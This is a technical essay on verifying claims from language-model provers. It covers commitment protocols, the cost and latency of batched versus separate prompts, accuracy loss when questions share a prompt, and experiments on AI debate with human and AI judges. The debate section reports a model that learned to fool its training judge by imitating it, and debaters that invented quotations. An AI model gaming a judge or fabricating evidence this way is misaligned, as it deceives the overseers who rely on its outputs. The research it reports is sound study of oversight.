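In the constant-round protocol, the prover condenses the record of all its queries and answers into one short hash before the verifier asks anything. It then shows, in a constant number of rounds, that it knows a record that matches the hash and leads to the claimed output. The verifier asks to see 2/ε random entries together and puts the same questions to the outside source. If ε is 0.1, the verifier checks 20 entries, and if more than a tenth of the answers are wrong, the sample misses them all with probability at most 12 per cent. The number of dependent levels does not matter, because the prover cannot change an early answer after it learns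 which later entries the verifier wants to see. This holds only if the prover cannot find two records with the same hash.

In the fourth protocol, the computation need not be robust, but the outside source must follow a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its queries and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, asks for both polynomials' values there, and checks them with a single question to the source. If any recorded answer is wrong, the check fails at almost every point, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, just as two different lines in the sum-check protocol meet at most once. Opening the commitments takes about log n rounds. A database can be put into this form, but nobody knows how to do the same for a human expert's judgement.

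## Latency, context and judging time when the prover is a language model

A verifier can ask a language model many independent questions about the same material in three ways. It can ask them one after another in a growing conversation (sequential repetition), put them all in one prompt (a batch), or give each question its own context containing only the material and that question (fresh copies). *QSTN* (2025) describes software for giving questionnaires to language models. The software offers the same three options, called sequential, battery and single-item.

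In the theory, a batch counts as one round however long its answers are. A language model writes its answers one token at a time, so a single round can take minutes. The number of rounds is therefore a poor guide to how long the verifier waits or how much it pays.

### How much text the model has to read

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose the material is p tokens long, each of the n questions takes q tokens and each answer takes a tokens. In a growing conversation, the input for question k contains the material, the first k questions and the k − 1 earlier answers, for a total of p + kq + (k − 1)a tokens. Summing over all n questions gives the first formula in the table. The last column assumes 20,000 tokens of material (about 15,000 words), 50 questions of 100 tokens each and answers of 400 tokens each.

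| Arrangement | Input tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growing conversation | np + nq + (q + a)n(n − 1)/2 | 1,617,500 |
| One prompt | p + nq | 25,000 |
| Separate contexts | np + nq | 1,005,000 |

The model writes the same 20,000 tokens of answers in all three cases. Going from 50 questions to 100 doubles the input to about 2 million tokens for separate contexts but almost triples it to 4.5 million for the conversation, because the conversation's last term grows with the square of n.

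Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. On recent Claude models, this reasoning stays in the conversation by default and later counts as input, according to Anthropic's guide *Prompt caching*. If each answer comes with 1,600 tokens of reasoning, the conversation's input rises to about 3.6 million tokens. The input for the other two arrangements stays the same.

### What it costs when the model can reuse its reading

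The formulas assume that the model reprocesses its whole input for every question. Prompt caching avoids most of this work because the server reuses stored results for text the model has already processed.

Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of ordinary input to Claude Fable 5.2, $10 for input that it also stores, $0.20 for stored input reused in a later request, and $40 for output. Rereading stored text 40 times therefore costs as much as reading it once at the ordinary price.

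In a growing conversation, the storage price applies to the latest answer and question in each request, and the reuse price applies to everything before them. With separate contexts, the first request stores the material and the other 49 reuse it. The next table shows the resulting costs for the example, including $0.80 for the answers.

| Arrangement | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Growing conversation | $13.74 | $1.56 |
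| One prompt | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Separate contexts | $8.84 | $1.24 |

Separate contexts cost almost nine times as much as one prompt if input isn't reused, but only 24 cents more if it is. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*, a comparison of providers, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices except for reused input, which costs $0.40. At that rate, the separate contexts cost $1.43 and the conversation costs $1.88.

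The difference is larger when the material is long. With 500,000 tokens of records, one prompt costs $4.84, while 50 separate contexts cost $10.74 with reuse and about $201 without it.

To get these savings, the verifier has to put the material first and keep it identical in every request. Even a timestamp at the top of the prompt prevents reuse. Stored text is also available only once the first response has started, so if the verifier sends all 50 requests at once, none of them can reuse the material. It should send one, wait for the answer to begin, and then send the other 49. OpenAI also lets developers store a text in advance with a request that produces no output. However, its stored results are on individual machines, and traffic above 15 requests a minute can spill over to machines that do not have them, so some of the 49 requests might be billed at full price.

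Stored text also expires. On Claude models it lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it. A program that asks its next question immediately will never reach this limit, but if a person spends ten minutes on each answer, every request stores the whole conversation so far again, and the total for the example rises to about $17. Paying $16 per million tokens for storage that lasts an hour reduces the total to $1.83.

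A verifier that can wait for its answers may pay less. Anthropic's rate card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists batch processing at half price, and customers can combine this discount with the one for reused text. If the same terms apply to Fable 5.2, the separate contexts would cost about 62 cents.

### How long the verifier waits

Let L be the delay before the model starts to answer and r the number of tokens it writes per second. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the cloud company Vercel, lists a delay of 1.9 seconds and a speed of 62 tokens per second for the model of that name. Both vary with load and prompt length, so the times in the table are rough estimates. The table covers 50 questions, with 400 tokens per answer in one column and 2,000 in the other, as for a model that reasons before answering.

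| Arrangement | Waiting time | 400 tokens each | 2,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing conversation | n(L + a/r) | 7 minutes | 28 minutes |
| One prompt | L + na/r | 5 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Separate contexts | 2L + a/r | 10 seconds | 36 seconds |

Putting all 50 questions in one prompt saves 49 rounds but less than two minutes. The model still writes the answers one after another, so the verifier saves only the delays between them. Using separate contexts is much faster because the model writes all the answers at the same time. The formula for separate contexts includes L twice because the other requests wait for the first response to begin.

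A single prompt can also hit the limit on response length. Vercel lists this limit as 128,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, enough for 64 answers of 2,000 tokens each.

A model takes longer to start answering when its prompt is long. In 2024, Anthropic reported that reusing a stored prompt of 100,000 tokens cut this delay from 11.5 to 2.4 seconds, and that reuse in a ten-turn conversation cut it from about 10 seconds to 2.5. Reuse matters most in a growing conversation because the delay occurs before every answer.

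Once the model can reuse text it has already processed, the growing conversation is the slowest and most expensive of the three for independent questions. Its main use is for questions that depend on earlier answers, though it also lets the verifier stop at the first failed check.

A verifier could also compromise by running five prompts of ten questions each. In the example this costs $1.06, 18 cents less than separate contexts, but takes just over a minute, more than six times as long.

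### Accuracy when questions share a prompt

Several experiments have found that an honest model often answers questions worse in a batch than one at a time. The product rule for single provers does not rule this out, because it limits only how often a cheating prover can win a batch.

In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave 34 reasoning models several questions in one prompt and compared the results with those from asking one question at a time. Every question appeared once in each position, so none benefited more than the others from coming first. The prompts contained 3 to 12 easy questions, 3 to 9 of medium difficulty, or 2 to 5 from a hard mathematics competition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for single questions and then averaged over the shared prompts.

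| Model | Easy (GSM8K) | Medium (MATH500) | Hard (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2 → 96.2 | 97.0 → 92.1 | 81.7 → 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 93.7 → 93.1 | 90.0 → 82.4 | 73.3 → 49.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.2 → 91.3 | 97.2 → 69.9 | 76.7 → 26.6 |

Putting several questions in one prompt barely affected accuracy on easy questions but lowered it considerably on hard ones. Pan and colleagues attribute much of the loss to "overthinking", in which a model writes long, redundant reasoning even for simple problems. Models trained to reason briefly lost less. Of two small models that scored about 57 per cent on single questions, the one with this training fell to 46 per cent in shared prompts and the other fell to 28 per cent. Running out of space does not seem to be the cause, since raising the response limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens changed little.

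These losses reduce completeness. Suppose an honest prover passes 81.7 per cent of checks when it gets them singly and 52.5 per cent when they share a prompt, while a cheat passes 40 per cent either way. The threshold rule needs a number of copies proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the honest prover's pass rate minus the cheat's. Sharing a prompt cuts Δ from 0.417 to 0.125, so the verifier needs about 11 times as many copies, which far outweighs any savings from sharing.

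Much larger numbers of items lower a model's success rate even when each item is easy. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested 16 models on eight tasks, such as counting how many film reviews are positive. Each prompt contained between 2 and 2,000 items, all of which every model had got right when given them one at a time. The success rate fell slightly until the prompt held somewhere between 20 and 100 items, then dropped sharply, and at 2,000 items it was below 20 per cent for every model. The number of items mattered more than the length of the text, and shuffling the items made little difference.

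These scores understate how accurate the individual answers were, because the models had to give one combined result, which a single mistake could spoil. On all the tasks except arithmetic, the average success rate stayed above 60 per cent for prompts with fewer than 50 items. If errors are independent and never cancel out, a 60 per cent success rate on 50 items means the model gets about 99 per cent of the individual items right. That would satisfy a verifier that accepts once the number of correct answers reaches a suitable threshold, but one that requires all 50 to be correct would reject an honest prover 40 per cent of the time.

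In smaller tests, older models performed worse with even a few items per prompt than with one. In *Extracting Social Connections from Finnish Karelian Refugee Interviews Using LLMs* (2025), models had to find the social ties that people mentioned. When a prompt contained three interviews instead of one, GPT-4's F-score, which combines the share of ties found with the share of findings that are correct, fell by 5.3 points, and GPT-3.5's fell by 1.7. In *BatchGEMBA* (2025), where models graded translations, grading quality fell for every model as soon as a prompt contained two examples, and only the GPT-4o family kept more than half of its single-example quality.

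*Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports, by contrast, that larger batches made models reason more briefly with minimal effect on accuracy, and that shared prompts sometimes did better. Given a simple question on its own, DeepSeek-R1 would find the right answer early, then keep rechecking it, and in extreme cases it failed to answer at all. When the question was batched with similar ones, it answered concisely. These results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues if easy questions need little reasoning and accuracy on hard ones falls when models reason less.

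Answers in a shared prompt can also influence one another. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for researchers in public administration, warns of this anchoring and recommends one question per request when cost is no concern. At late-2026 prices for reused text, cost is rarely a strong reason to combine questions.

None of these experiments included Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may handle shared prompts better. The models also had no reason to deceive anyone, so the results reflect honest mistakes and do not estimate the soundness error.

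### What extra turns add to a debate

Experiments on AI debate vary the number of turns within a single check. Each turn responds to the one before, so adding turns makes the check deeper rather than repeating it independently. The results therefore cannot show how fast the error falls as the number of independent copies grows.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared one, two and three turns during training. The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker Gemini model, the judge, as the reward. With one turn, the model played Alice, and the judge saw only her solution. With two, the model also played Bob, who criticised the solution. With three, Alice replied to the criticism. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

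With one turn, Alice learned to fool the judge, and rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial.

Bob's criticism kept the judge reliable for much longer, with accuracy staying near its peak. That peak was 74.7 per cent with two turns and 72.6 per cent with one, compared with 77.3 per cent when the reward came from the correct answers. Staying near the peak matters more in practice than the small two-point gain, because someone without the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

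In preliminary experiments with their standard judge, Kenton and colleagues found that three turns had no advantage over two. When they stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited the verdict to fewer than 50 words, three turns did better than two, and two better than one. With three turns, this weakened judge reached almost the same accuracy as the standard judge did with two.

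The extra turn did not make the arguments more honest. With the weakened judge, Bob's critiques often contained invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice's replies relied on capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics than with two turns.

Without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques and replies to 150 words, though this leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

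*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) also reports diminishing returns from extra rounds in a pilot. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model discussed 50 graduate-level science questions and settled each by majority vote. Most of the gain in accuracy came between rounds one and four. Because the models speak in turn, four rounds require twelve sequential messages. The pilot had no judge and no model assigned to defend a false answer, so it does not show how many rounds a verifier needs to expose a lie.

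The main experiment shows how strongly answers in a shared conversation can depend on one another. Xu and colleagues looked at questions on which the stronger and weaker models disagreed when asked separately and the group then adopted one of the two answers. Averaged over four sets of questions, the group adopted the stronger model's answer 80 per cent of the time when that model spoke first and 59 per cent when it spoke last. Having the stronger model speak last also lowered the group's accuracy by about two points. In one example, the stronger model was right in a separate context but switched to the wrong answer after reading two weaker models' matching responses.

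A single exchange can improve accuracy, although asking a better model may work just as well. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) had pairs of small models exchange feedback once on questions about etiquette in 75 countries. A larger model decided the answer when the two still disagreed. Of the 21 pairings, 20 were more accurate than the small models working alone, but only two matched the larger model's own score of 79.2 per cent.

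### Human judges and their time

A judge's ability affects the result at least as much as the number of rounds. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) fixed debates at three rounds and compared human and AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, up to 100 words each. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

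Among 92 people who each read one debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison group that questioned a single model arguing for one side, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Confidence in that group still rose by 16 points.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, but that drop was not statistically significant. A verifier therefore cannot assume that a debate that helps people will also help an AI judge that replaces them.

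Human judgements did not improve when groups of two to four people discussed the debate for 3 to 10 minutes. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. When the researchers combined the separate votes of three people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Combining votes takes three times as much reading, and the votes are not independent checks, since a misleading debate can mislead all three readers.

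Three rounds of debate come to at most 600 words, which a judge could read in about three minutes, assuming 200 words a minute, plus time to think. Another round of 100-word turns would add about a minute of reading and four seconds of writing, if both models write at once at the speed listed for GPT-6 Astra.

Repeating debates to make up for an unreliable judge would take far longer. If a judge is right 57.6 per cent of the time, a majority vote needs about 230 judgements to reach 99 per cent accuracy, even if the errors are independent. At three minutes each, that is about 11.5 hours of reading for one claim. Several people can share the reading, but holding the debates in parallel does not reduce the total reading time.
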